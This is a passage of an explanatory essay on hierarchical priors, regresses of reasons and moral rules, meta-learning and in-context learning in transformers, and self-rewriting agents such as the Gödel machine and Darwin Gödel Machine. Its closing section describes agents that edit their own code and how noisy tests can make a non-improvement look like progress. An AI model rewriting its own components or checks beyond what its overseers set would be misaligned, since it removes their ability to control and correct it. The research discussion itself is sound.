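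The link might also vary from level to level. A designer could reasonably think that more general truths about people carry over more reliably to the level below. Suppose that a − b is 3/4 for the lowest link, 8/9 for the next, then 15/16, and so on. The product of these numbers never falls below 1/2, so the top keeps at least half its influence however many levels there are. When every a − b is between 0 and 1, the top's influence approaches zero only if the shortfalls from 1 add up to infinity. Here they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only about 0.64.

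### Reasons without a first reason

The same arithmetic applies to an ancient puzzle about knowledge. If a belief needs a good reason, and that reason needs another, we seem to need either a first reason or infinitely many. In *Fading Foundations*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg start from the idea that good reasons typically make a claim more likely without guaranteeing it.

To apply the chain, read "state A" as "this claim is true" and let the level above be the reason for the claim. Then a is the probability of the claim if the reason is true, and b its probability if the reason is false. Numbering the links from the bottom, the probability of the lowest claim is

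b₁ + (a₁ − b₁)b₂ + (a₁ − b₁)(a₂ − b₂)b₃ + …

and so on up the chain. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3 at every link, this is 0.3 + 0.18 + 0.108 + …, which adds up to 0.75. No first reason appears in the sum. In a chain of finite length there would be one more term, the probability of the first reason multiplied by all the differences. The foundation fades if that product goes to zero.

This answers part of Savage's complaint, because an infinite hierarchy can produce a definite probability. Someone who wants every number justified will still ask where 0.9 and 0.3 came from. The endless chain removes the need to justify a first reason, but the probability it produces depends on its infinitely many links.

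### Endless hierarchies of priors

In most statistical models, levels contain numbers, such as averages, rather than two states. In *Infinite hierarchies and prior distributions*, Roberts and Rosenthal (2000) asked what happens to the lowest number as the designer adds levels without limit. They fixed the top number at a constant and, for most of their results, used the same link between each level and the next.

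One natural way to link the levels is to make each number equal to the one above it plus an independent random error that averages zero. If the error has finite variance and a bounded probability density, the distribution at the bottom flattens as levels are added, meaning that the ratio between the probabilities of any two intervals of equal length approaches one. This happens regardless of the top level or the exact shape of the error.

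Suppose the number at the bottom is the extra months of life that Omar wants from a gruelling treatment. He has given only his first answer, 20, with the same error as before (a standard deviation of 12 months). Each link adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 6 months. One designer sets the top at 10 months and another, quite wrongly, sets it at 100.

| Links between the top and Omar | Weight on Omar's answer | Estimate if the top is 10 | Estimate if the top is 100 |
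|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 12.0 | 84.0 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 17.1 | 42.9 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 19.6 | 23.1 |

A bad top does much less damage with a hundred links than with one, but a good top also helps much less. With one link and a top of 10, the assistant uses what it knows about patients in general to discount a single erratic answer. With a hundred links, it takes the answer nearly at face value because its prior for Omar contains hardly any information. That prior has spread out to a standard deviation of 60 months, and it gives a 43% probability that he would accept the treatment even if it shortened his life.

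The limit depends on the kind of link the designer chose. For a quantity that must be positive, it may be more natural to multiply by a random factor at each level than to add an error. If the logarithm of the factor averages zero and meets the same conditions as the error did, Roberts and Rosenthal show that the density at x approaches a multiple of 1/x. Omar's number is then as likely to lie between 1 and 12 months as between 12 and 144, whereas under the flat limit the longer interval is twelve times as likely. The designer can't learn which limit is right by adding levels, even infinitely many.

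A small bias in the link also continues to have an effect however many levels are added. If each normal error has mean m and variance v, the density at x divided by the density at y approaches e raised to the power m(x − y)/v. With a mean error of one month and a variance of 36, 20 months becomes 1.32 times as probable as 10, and 50 months about three times as probable as 10. Other well-behaved errors with a nonzero mean produce a similar tilt, though its size depends on the whole distribution of the error. Some errors are so erratic that their variance is infinite, and for the Cauchy distribution, a standard example, the limit is flat even with a drift.

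Roberts and Rosenthal also cover links that settle into a fixed distribution whatever the starting point, as the two-state chain does when its probability of A approaches 0.75. They say that such links don't often arise in statistical models. For links in general, they suggest requiring recurrence, which roughly means that a long chain keeps returning to every region instead of drifting off for good. A standard version of recurrence, together with a condition that rules out regular cycles, makes the bottom's dependence on the top vanish. They argue that a link without recurrence expresses a bias, so someone who wants an uninformative prior should avoid it. That may be sensible advice for choosing a link, but it doesn't show that the top's influence vanishes for every link.

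Statisticians often use flat and 1/x priors as defaults when they have no particular prior in mind. Neither adds up to 1 over its whole range, so both need data before they yield probabilities. *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, by Kass and Wasserman, reviews many such defaults and concludes that it is dangerous to trust any of them when the sample is small relative to the number of unknowns. An assistant with one answer from each of its patients has such a sample.

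### What the patient reveals about the top

In a comment on Good's chapter, the statistician Morris DeGroot considered whether fading also works in the other direction. He compared a hierarchy to a line of descent, where someone's height is evidence about their father's height and weaker evidence about their grandfather's. DeGroot and Prem Goel had shown that, by several standard measures, we can expect to learn less from the observations about higher levels of a hierarchy. Roberts and Rosenthal summarise the work as showing that the top level's influence on the bottom never increases as levels are added. The result requires each level to depend on higher levels only through the one directly above it. It doesn't imply that the influence falls to zero. If each level exactly copies the one above, for example, the condition holds and the influence stays constant.

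The symmetric two-state chain shows how fast the information can drop. Suppose the assistant thinks the top is equally likely to be A or B, and then learns the state of the lowest level for certain. If the top is one step up, the assistant gains an average of 0.53 bits of information about it, out of a possible 1. At five steps the gain is 0.08 bits, and at ten it is less than 0.01. Adding levels therefore reduces both the harm a mistaken top can do to one patient and the evidence of the mistake in that patient's data.

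The top's influence can still show up across many patients. If one top sits above 1,000 separate chains of ten levels, about 554 of them will end in A when the top is A, and about 446 when it is B. That difference is easy to detect, and it shows that the top can have considerable influence on the total even when it has little on any one chain. A designer who cares about how many clinics the assistant misjudges should still consider the top, even though it shifts each clinic's probability by only 0.05.

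Tom Leonard, another discussant in the volume that Bernardo and colleagues edited, thought Good had underestimated how sensitive results can be to a hyperprior. Good had worked on estimating the shares of a population that fall into several categories. The formula was

estimated share = (number seen in the category + c) ÷ (total number seen + c × number of categories)

where a larger c pulls the shares closer to equality. Good put a hyperprior on c and found that moderate changes to it made little difference. Leonard replied that the probability of the data doesn't fall to zero as c grows, so the data never fully rule out enormous values. A change to the hyperprior far out in its tail can therefore alter the estimates substantially.

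Suppose 60 of a clinic's 100 patients put comfort first. With c = 1, the estimated share is about 0.60, and this count has a probability of 0.0099. With an enormous c, the estimate is 0.50, and the count has a probability of 0.0108. The data are therefore slight evidence for the enormous c, even though it makes the assistant ignore them. If the hyperprior gives the two values equal probability, the estimate is 0.55. If it gives the enormous value only 1%, the estimate stays at 0.60. A count of 600 out of 1,000 would be overwhelming evidence against the enormous c, so in this example Leonard's worry applies mainly to small samples. Good's claim about woolliness holds in many models, but a designer has to check it in each one.

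### Fading through data

A prior can also lose its influence because the assistant learns a lot about the patient. Suppose two assistants share a human model, but one starts with a probability of 0.9 that their patient puts comfort first and the other starts with 0.2. The patient actually puts long life first, and so accepts gruelling treatments 60% of the time.

After 20 choices, 12 of them acceptances, the assistants' probabilities for comfort are 0.16 and 0.005. After 50 choices with the same proportion of acceptances, they are 0.0006 and 0.00002. The two assistants' odds for comfort still differ by the initial factor of 36, because each choice multiplies both by the same amount. The difference stops mattering only because both odds approach zero.

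Each choice multiplies the odds by about 0.83 on average (the geometric mean), so it takes about 19 choices to offset a factor of 36. Someone planning their medical care might face such a decision two or three times. How fast a prior fades depends on how differently people with different values behave. If the probabilities of acceptance were 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0.3 and 0.6, one or two choices would be enough.

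David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about this in 1962. Suppose that observer A gives a nonzero probability to every event that observer B does, including events that concern the infinite future. Then B can be certain (with probability 1) that, as both see the same data, their forecasts of everything still to come will grow arbitrarily close. If B also gives a nonzero probability to every event that A does, then A can be certain of this too. The theorem doesn't include a bound on how long this will take.

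Opinions merge only if observers agree closely enough about which long-run events are possible, as well as which finite records are. Suppose one assistant is sure that patients accept 30% of the time in the long run, and another is sure of 60%. Both consider every finite record of acceptances and refusals possible, but the event "the long-run share is 30%" has probability 1 for the first and 0 for the second, and their forecasts never get any closer. For the same reason, no amount of data reconciles an assistant that gives "independence first" a probability of zero with one that doesn't.

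Blackwell and Dubins's theorem is also about forecasts, and two assistants can make the same forecasts while disagreeing about values. Suppose one has the usual human model and the other has the same model with its two probabilities of acceptance reversed. Both watch a patient who accepts 60% of the time. The first becomes sure that the patient wants a long life, and the second that the patient wants comfort. Their forecasts merge, since both correctly predict that the patient will go on accepting 60% of the time, but their recommendations are opposite.

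Even with a shared human model, the data must discriminate between the hypotheses. Suppose one hypothesis is that a patient wants a long life for its own sake, and another is that the patient wants it only to see a grandchild grow up. If both hypotheses assign the same probability to every observed choice, the odds between them stay where the prior set them. An assistant advising the patient after the grandchild's death would then be relying on its designer's guess about which hypothesis is true.

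### Priors that data do not correct

A prior is consistent if, whatever the truth is, the probabilities eventually concentrate around it as data accumulate. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, set out when this happens. If each observation has a finite number of possible outcomes, like the roll of a die, it is enough that the prior doesn't exclude the true probabilities of those outcomes. The same holds for smooth models with a finite number of unknown parameters. (When the parameters can vary continuously, not excluding a value means giving some probability to every neighbourhood of it.)

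In 1948 Joseph Doob proved a much more general result, which also covers infinite models. Someone who holds a prior can be certain, according to that prior, that their beliefs will converge on the truth. Convergence can fail only for a set of possible truths to which the prior gives probability zero. This is much less reassuring to a designer who worries that the prior is wrong than to someone who trusts it, because the actual truth might be in that set.

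David Freedman showed in 1963 that the exceptions can be serious. For a die with infinitely many faces, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, he constructed a prior that gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true face probabilities, yet updating it on more and more rolls concentrates probability on the wrong values. In a precise topological sense, most combinations of a prior and a truth for this die fail to converge on the truth. Freedman also found families of priors that always converge on it. The simplest divides probability like a stick, giving face 1 a random fraction of the whole, face 2 a random fraction of what remains, and so on.

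Diaconis and Freedman report that putting a hyperprior over finitely many consistent priors always gives a consistent mixture. But they had earlier found that a mixture of infinitely many can be inconsistent, even when all of them are Dirichlet priors, a standard consistent type. A designer who adds a level for safety may therefore lose a guarantee that each lower-level prior had. The guarantee survives if there is a limit on how heavily any Dirichlet prior in the mixture is weighted relative to the data.

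Diaconis and Freedman say that Bayesians tended to answer the 1963 example with "Oh, nobody would ever use a prior like that". So they examined a method that a working statistician had proposed for measuring a quantity when the errors have an unknown distribution. It puts one prior on the quantity and a Dirichlet-based prior on the error distribution. For some error distributions with three peaks, the estimate never converges. In a large sample, it is about equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. The plain average of the observations would have converged. The method does work if the error distribution rises to a single peak and then falls, but the user would need to know something about the errors to rule out the failure.

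None of this is a danger for the assistant with two hypotheses and a correct human model, but it becomes one as designers make the space of possible values richer.

### Not knowing how to act under uncertainty

Moral philosophers discuss a similar regress about actions instead of beliefs. Andrew Sepielli's essay *Should you look before you leap*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, starts with someone who is unsure whether utilitarianism is true. This person might adopt a meta-rule for acting under moral uncertainty, such as maximising expected moral value. But they could also be unsure about the meta-rule, then about the meta-meta-rule for choosing between meta-rules, and so on. If they need guidance for every uncertainty, it seems they can never act on guidance.

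In practice, people stop consciously doubting after a level or two and act, but Sepielli doesn't think this solves the problem. A doctor who is unsure whether a medicine is safe for a child might prescribe it despite these doubts, or might lose them after a big gulp of coffee and then prescribe it. Neither would reassure the child's parents. Sepielli concludes that meta-rules delay moral recklessness without eliminating it. Going up a level is still worthwhile, because someone who notices several plausible meta-rules but acts on only one gives the others no weight, even though they think the others might be correct.

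Under some conditions the regress settles by itself. Suppose a treatment is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10 to a patient. A doctor assigns probability 0.6 to a rule that values an uncertain option at its average, and 0.4 to a cautious rule that values it halfway between its average and its worst possible value. The average rule values the treatment at 5 and the cautious rule at 2.5. The doctor is now unsure between 5 and 2.5, and can apply both rules again to that uncertainty, with the same probabilities.

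| Round | Average rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 3.70 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 3.61 | 3.54 |
| 5 | 3.58 | 3.56 |

The two values close in on 25/7, or about 3.57. If the alternative is a treatment worth 3.6 for certain, both rules favour the alternative from the fifth round on. The doctor has reached a decision without being certain of either rule at any level. (If the alternative were worth exactly 25/7, no finite number of rounds would show that the two treatments were equally good, though a short proof would.)

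For this to work in general, there must be a finite number of rules, all of which give an answer in every case and measure value on the same scale. Every rule must compromise, meaning that its answer lies strictly between the lowest and highest possible values when these differ. Small changes in the values must produce only small changes in its answer. The person must also have the same rules, with the same probabilities, at every level. Without the last two conditions, the range of answers can shrink forever without closing, just as the top of the two-state chain kept half its influence when the links became more and more reliable. The person would then need a further rule for the range left after infinitely many levels, and could be unsure about that rule too.

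Rules that don't compromise between possibilities cause more trouble. Suppose the doctor gives 99% to the average rule and 1% to a rule that values every option at its worst possibility. The worst-case rule gives 0 at every round, so each round lowers the average rule's answer by 1%. That answer is 5 after the first round, about 1.8 after a hundred, and approaches 0, so a rule that the doctor considers almost certainly wrong determines the result. If the doctor also gives some probability to a best-case rule, the answers range from 0 to 10 no matter how many rounds are added. The regress doesn't help people who take such rules even slightly seriously at every level, as many probably should.

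When the answers converge, their limit depends on the probabilities the doctor repeats at every level, much as the two-state chain's limit depended on its link. If the average rule had a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.6, the value would settle at 2.94.

Tarsney, in *Metanormative Regress*, takes the regress to show that at least one norm must bind agents whatever they believe about it. If the authority of every norm depended on the agent's beliefs about it, an agent who was uncertain at every level would never be rationally permitted to do anything, which is hard to accept. Some philosophers think the binding norm is simply the true morality. Tarsney points out that, on this view, someone convinced by good arguments that eating factory-farmed meat is a serious wrong ought to eat it anyway if it is in fact permissible and slightly better for them than any other diet.

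Tarsney instead fixes a single norm one level up, the enkratic principle, which roughly requires people to act in line with their beliefs about what they ought to do. What a person should do can still depend on their moral beliefs, but the principle would apply even to someone who had good reasons to reject it. Tarsney accepts this in order to stop the regress. The regress argument alone doesn't establish that the enkratic principle is the right norm to fix, so Tarsney has to defend that choice on other grounds.

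## Learned update rules and what the outer training process fixes

So far, designers have had to choose every prior, link and rule by thinking about it. They can also use meta-learning, in which a training process finds an update rule by trying many candidates on many tasks. Meta-learning uses two loops. In the inner loop, a learner learns from one task's data. In the outer loop, another process measures how well the learner does afterwards and adjusts the settings that control how it learns.

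Call those settings θ. The outer loop looks for the θ that minimises

Σₜ P(t) · E[Lₜ(θ, D)]

where P(t) is the probability of task t, D is the data the learner gets from that task, and Lₜ(θ, D) is its loss, meaning its error on fresh data from the same task after it has learned from D. E averages over the data it might get.

Take the assistant that estimates how many extra months of life Omar would want from a gruelling treatment. Earlier, its designer used a formula that needed to know how much patients differ (a standard deviation of 6 months) and how erratic their answers are (12 months). Now the designer specifies only the form of the rule,

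estimate = w × (the patient's answer) + (1 − w) × c

and leaves the outer loop to find w and c from the records of past patients who each gave two answers. The outer loop applies the rule to a patient's first answer and scores the estimate by its squared distance from the second. If patients average 10 months, the average score is

144w² + (1 − w)²(36 + (c − 10)²) + 144

The final 144 comes from the error in the second answer, which no rule can remove. The rest is smallest, at 28.8, when c = 10 and w = 0.2. The Bayesian formula gives the same c and w, but this time nobody had to supply the standard deviations.

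The outer loop needs something to score against. If patients overstate their true number by five months in both answers, c settles at 15 and the estimates average five months too high, but the score is exactly as good as before.

### What many tasks buy

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), which first appeared in 2000, gives a general answer to how many tasks an outer loop needs. A learner's hypothesis space is the set of answers it will consider. A larger space is more likely to contain a good answer, but the learner needs more data to find it. Baxter gives the learner a family of hypothesis spaces and a set of related tasks, drawn from a fixed distribution that Baxter calls the environment. The learner picks a space that contains good answers to its training tasks. Baxter proved that with enough tasks, and enough examples of each, a space that does well on the training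 tasks will very probably do nearly as well, on average, on new tasks from the same environment.

The gain is easiest to see when a neural network learns features that all the tasks share. In the clinic, these might be how painful a treatment is and how long it keeps someone away from home. If a network with W weights computes k features and the learner trains on n tasks, the number of examples it needs from each task grows roughly as k + W/n. With 10 features and 1,000 weights, that is 1,010 examples for a single task, 110 per task for ten tasks and 20 per task for a hundred, all multiplied by a constant that depends on the accuracy required. Once the learner has the features, it needs only about k examples for a new task, times a similar constant. Baxter also describes an experiment in which he and Peter Bartlett trained a measure of similarity on 400 Japanese characters and then used it,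 unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

The designer has to supply the family of hypothesis spaces, a choice Baxter calls the learner's hyper-bias. If no space in the family suits the environment, more tasks won't help. If the family's only member is the space of all possible functions, the learner has nothing to choose between and gets no better at new tasks. Baxter argues that the hyper-bias is still often much easier to get right than the bias. A designer who doesn't know which features matter can still say that a small set of useful features probably exists, and supply a flexible network to look for it. Kemp and colleagues similarly hope that the assumptions at the top of a hierarchy can become so general that no one would object to them.

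Baxter's guarantee also applies only to the average across tasks in the environment. If the best answers in the learned space have an average error of 0.05, the best answer for up to one task in ten could have an error of 0.5. In a clinic, those tasks might involve the patients with the most unusual values.

### Gradient steps as a prior

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A popular method called MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) learns starting weights θ from which one or a few gradient steps on a small sample from a new task lead to good performance on more data from that task.

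Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, showed that this approximates empirical Bayes. Imagine that each task j has its own ideal weights φⱼ, drawn from a prior that depends on θ. The probability of all the data is then

P(data | θ) = Πⱼ ∫ P(dataⱼ | φⱼ) P(φⱼ | θ) dφⱼ

where Πⱼ means multiplying over the tasks and the integral averages over all the weights that task j might have. Empirical Bayes picks the θ that maximises this probability. For a large network, the integral is too hard to compute. MAML in effect replaces it with a single value of φⱼ, namely the weights that gradient descent reaches from θ after its few steps. The negative logarithm of the result is the total loss on the further data from each task, which is what MAML minimises.

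The prior is still present in this calculation, through the small number of steps. Suppose gradient descent starts from 10 months, Omar answers 20, and each step covers a fifth of the remaining distance.

| Steps | Estimate | Weight on Omar's answer | Standard deviation between patients that gives the same weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 2 | 13.6 | 0.36 | 9 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 0.67 | 17 |
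| 10 | 18.9 | 0.89 | 35 |

Stopping after one step gives the same estimate as assuming that patients differ with a standard deviation of 6 months, and stopping after ten is like assuming 35 months. A designer who picks the number of steps to save computing time therefore also picks a prior over how much people vary, perhaps without noticing.

Grant and colleagues show that the match is exact for linear regression with squared error, where a few steps of gradient descent find the most probable weights under a normal prior centred on θ. But this prior is strange because its spread depends on the step size, the number of steps and the inputs in the data. If Omar had given four answers and the loss averaged over them, one step would correspond to a standard deviation of 3 months instead of 6, even though how much patients differ from one another surely doesn't depend on how many questions Omar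 answered.

For nonlinear networks the equivalence is looser. The weights after a few steps need not be the most probable ones under any prior a person would have written down. A single value of φⱼ is also a poor substitute for the average when very different weights fit the task's data about equally well. Grant and colleagues propose a correction that accounts for how sharply the probability peaks around that value.

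### Memory as Bayesian updating

In another kind of meta-learning, the network's weights stay fixed during a task, and it adapts only through what it stores in its memory. The outer loop draws a task at random, resets the memory to a fixed starting state and shows the network a sequence of T observations. Before each one, the network assigns a probability to every possible observation, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observation that came next. After a batch of sequences, the outer loop adjusts the weights to lower the total penalty.

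Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why this leads to Bayesian prediction. The penalty depends on the observations but not on which task produced them. The network therefore does best, on average, by matching the frequencies in the whole mixture of tasks:

P(next | past) = Σₜ P(t | past) · P(next | t, past)

These are the predictions of a Bayesian whose prior is the distribution of training tasks.

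We can check this with 1,000 patients like the one in the first worked example. Of these, 620 put comfort first and 380 put long life first. When the doctors offer a gruelling treatment, 186 of the first group and 228 of the second accept it. When they offer another, about 56 of the 186 and 137 of the 228 accept again. So 193 of the 414 patients who accepted once, or about 47%, accept a second time. A network that has reached the lowest possible penalty must therefore, after seeing one acceptance, give a probability of about 0.47 to a second. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.55 × 0.6 is about 0.47.

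The network's training data had no labels such as "comfort" or "long life". The network has learned to predict choices as if it had updated on the patient's priorities, but a designer who wants to identify those priorities still needs a model of how people's priorities affect their choices.

In a small demonstration, Ortega and colleagues trained a network with 20 memory cells to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. The ideal predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen, so its memory states form a regular grid. The researchers plotted the trained network's memory states and found a very similar grid.

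Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on 14 families of tasks whose ideal Bayesian solutions they could calculate. In ten families, the network had to predict the next observation. In the other four, it had to choose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They trained ten networks per family, on episodes of 20 steps. After training, the networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal Bayesian agents.

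They also compared the internal workings of the two kinds of agent by learning a mapping from the memory states of one to those of the other. The ideal agent could reproduce the network's computations very well, but the reverse was not always true. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks remember more than they need. For example, the ideal agent ends in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but a network may store the two separately.

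*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) lists two conditions for the equivalence: the network must be expressive enough to represent the Bayesian solution, and training must fully converge to it. The tasks the network meets in use must also come from the training distribution. Training does not fix what the network does after more than T observations, although in one of Mikulik and colleagues' examples, networks trained on 20 steps handled 30.

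Ortega and colleagues cite a bound that shows how much the task distribution matters. If a kind of patient makes up one in a thousand of the training tasks, an ideal network's total penalty on such a patient exceeds that of a predictor given the patient's kind from the start by at most about 10 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 1,000), however long the sequence. The bound is infinite for a kind of patient who never appears in training, which is again the problem of zero prior probability.

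Meta-learning can also happen unintentionally. Ortega and colleagues point out that a learner with limited memory, trained on one long stream of data, will repeatedly return to the same memory states. These returns divide the stream into something like separate tasks, so ordinary training can act as an outer loop. Designers then have little control over what the system meta-learns, which Ortega and colleagues describe as an open problem in AI safety.

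### What the outer loop leaves alone

Even when the outer loop works perfectly, it takes several things as given. The table lists them for the assistant that learned w = 0.2 and c = 10.

| Fixed part | Its effect on the assistant |
|---|---|
| Task distribution | At a new clinic where patients average 40 months, a typical first answer of 40 gives an estimate of 16. |
| Outer objective | The average squared error led to w = 0.2. Scoring by the worst-served patient, however unusual, would have led to w = 1. |
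| Architecture | The rule has only one weight, so it cannot trust a hesitant answer less than a firm one. |
| Outer optimiser | If the search had stopped early at w = 0.5, the average squared error would be 45 instead of 28.8. |
| Time horizon | The outer loop scored estimates after one answer only. If the assistant applies the same w to the average of sixteen answers, and that average is 20, it estimates 12 months when 18 would be best. |

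Designers may know little about some of these choices. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, say that researchers had hardly compared meta-learning methods for reinforcement learning. Ortega and colleagues warn that an outer objective of minimising average loss ignores how much the loss varies, which can produce strategies that fail badly when the training tasks differ from the real ones. They suggest changing the mix of training tasks in response to the learner's performance, so that it learns to be cautious.

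A designer could add a third loop to learn any of these, but that loop would need its own task distribution, objective and so on.

The assistant with a hyperprior over A and B could keep learning which prior suited its clinic for as long as it met new patients, but the assistant with w = 0.2 and c = 10 stopped learning about patients in general when its outer loop stopped. Some meta-learned systems can continue this kind of learning in use. If each training task is a whole clinic, with one patient after another, a network with memory can learn to revise its assumptions about the clinic as it goes. So when designers decide what counts as one task, they also decide which assumptions the system can still revise once it is in use.

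### Transformers that depart from their training prior

According to the theory, a fully trained network should have exactly the prior that its training tasks give it. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found that real networks can depart from that prior, and that departing from it can make them better at new tasks.

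They studied transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer can adapt to examples in its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers. Each example had eight random inputs and one output, the sum of the inputs weighted by the hidden numbers, plus noise. The transformer saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each one's output from its inputs and the earlier examples.

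Raventós and colleagues drew a fixed set of hidden lists from a normal distribution and trained the transformer only on those. They compared it with two ideal Bayesians. The narrow one gave equal probability to each list in the training set and zero to everything else. The broad one used the normal distribution as its prior.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the narrow Bayesian, excellent on the training tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, it began to beat the narrow Bayesian on new tasks while doing slightly worse on the training tasks. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training data per task generally moved the transformer towards the narrow Bayesian, while above it, more data moved the transformer towards the broad one. The narrow Bayesian has the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, so the transformer did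 well on new tasks because it had failed to minimise its outer objective.

Imprecise memory of the training tasks doesn't seem to explain the transformer's performance on new tasks by itself. Raventós and colleagues tested this by blurring the narrow prior, replacing each training task with a small cloud of similar ones and choosing the cloud size that worked best. The transformer still did better on new tasks than predictions based on the blurred prior. When they increased the length of the hidden lists from 8 to 32, the threshold also rose only moderately, to about 65,000 tasks, although the space of possible lists grows exponentially with their length.

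Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer an explanation. They model training as a contest between the narrow and the broad predictor. After N steps of training,

log odds of the narrow predictor = γN¹⁻ᵅ · ΔL − ΔK

where ΔL is how much lower its loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is a penalty for its extra complexity. The narrow predictor is more complex because it has to store every training task. (They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs.) Early in training, the penalty dominates and the broad predictor wins. Later, the evidence from the training data adds up and the narrow one can take over. With only three fitted constants, this model predicted the transformers' outputs very closely, with an average R² of 0.97 for linear regression (1 would be perfect).

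The transformers behaved as if they had two candidate priors and a hyperprior that favoured the simpler one. This hyperprior came from the network and the way it learns, without anyone specifying it. It was weaker in wider networks, which moved to the narrow predictor more readily.

If the model is right, training long enough on the same tasks should favour the narrow predictor even above the threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards it with many tasks, contrary to what Raventós and colleagues had reported. The time until the switch grew faster than the number of tasks. The switch could never happen if there are so many training tasks that the two predictors give almost the same answers.

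Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, derived the timing from the data alone, with no fitted constants. In their setting, each document consists of words drawn at random from one of D topics, and the vocabulary has K words. A general rule that works for any topic predicts each word with probability

(times the word has appeared so far + 1) ÷ (words so far + K)

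The number of documents a network needs to learn this rule doesn't depend on D, the number of training topics. The network can learn the specific training topics only when it has seen more words than there are numbers to learn, roughly D × K, where K is the vocabulary size. With 512 topics, a 32-word vocabulary and 128 words per document, this happens at around 128 documents. If there are enough topics, the network learns the general rule first. As the training data grow further, it specialises, and it gets worse at new topics while still improving on the training topics.

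One-layer transformers followed these predictions closely. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general solution must eventually be replaced as the data grow, unless something limits the network's parameters or its training. This suggests that the longest runs by Raventós and colleagues may have been too short to show the reversal, though it doesn't directly refute their results because their tasks were different.

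Other follow-ups find the same basic pattern in different set-ups. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds the same transition when the training tasks have more structure, and that it doesn't depend on the distribution of test tasks. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports on transformers trained on between 8 and 1,024 random processes. Throughout a million training steps, their behaviour matched one of four Bayesian predictors, two that generalised and two that memorised. The review of the field in *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (2026) likewise reports that task diversity determines which prior a network follows in experiments.

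### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, normally using a rule that researchers designed. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* used meta-learning to find an entire rule, including what the agent should predict and how it should learn from its predictions. *disco rl* (2025), the web page for a Nature paper by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, describes a much more powerful successor. The team ran a population of agents in many complex environments and used the agents' experience to improve the rule that all of them learned by.

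*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that a rule called Disco57 scored 13.86 on the Atari benchmark, a standard set of video games, and beat the rules that people had designed. The score is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. Disco57 also worked on ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, three benchmarks that weren't used to discover it. A second rule, Disco103, was discovered using a more varied set of environments and did even better.

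Oh and colleagues found that the agents' predictions under the discovered rule reflected events in the near future, such as large rewards and how random the agent's own choices were about to become. No designer had asked for these predictions, and they did not simply copy those in existing methods.

This is good evidence that an outer loop can find a rule that works well beyond its training environments. The rule that transferred was a way of learning to get reward. Agents still had to learn each new game, using the score it supplied. An assistant that meets a new patient gets no such score for its guesses about what the patient values.

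### Learners that rewrite themselves

The outer loop is separate from the learner in all these cases. Other systems apply the learner to its own code, which might seem to remove the need for a fixed outer loop.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the best-known theoretical version, the Gödel machine, in 2003. It may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. Whether it accepts a change therefore depends on its current utility function and the axioms its proofs start from. If one of those axioms is a mistaken human model, the machine could correctly prove that a harmful change is an improvement. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that the idea had no feasible implementation until powerful agents based on language models arrived.

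*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes one such system, which replaces the proof with experiments. A coding agent edits its own code to get better at coding. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions, picks some of them as parents, has them modify themselves, and tests the results. Keeping many versions lets it return to one that looked mediocre at first but leads to something better. The agent can rewrite its own components, but it cannot change how the system maintains the archive or selects parents. The paper leaves that for future work.

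Tests are much easier to get than proofs, but they can mislead. Suppose 100 modified agents can each solve exactly half of all problems of some kind. If we test each agent on 50 such problems, we should expect the best score to be about 68%. A system that keeps the top scorer would record a large improvement when nothing has improved. Retesting that agent on new problems would expose this error, but it would not show whether the benchmark measures the right thing.

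Later systems have made more of the process editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several:

- The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure of how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is, instead of looking only at the agent itself.
- Live-SWE-Agent rewrites the software around its language model, especially its tools, while it is working on a problem.
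- Gödel Agent changes its own code as it runs, and aims to search the whole space of possible agent designs.

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* also describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system whose procedure for making modifications can itself be modified, and reports gains across several domains.

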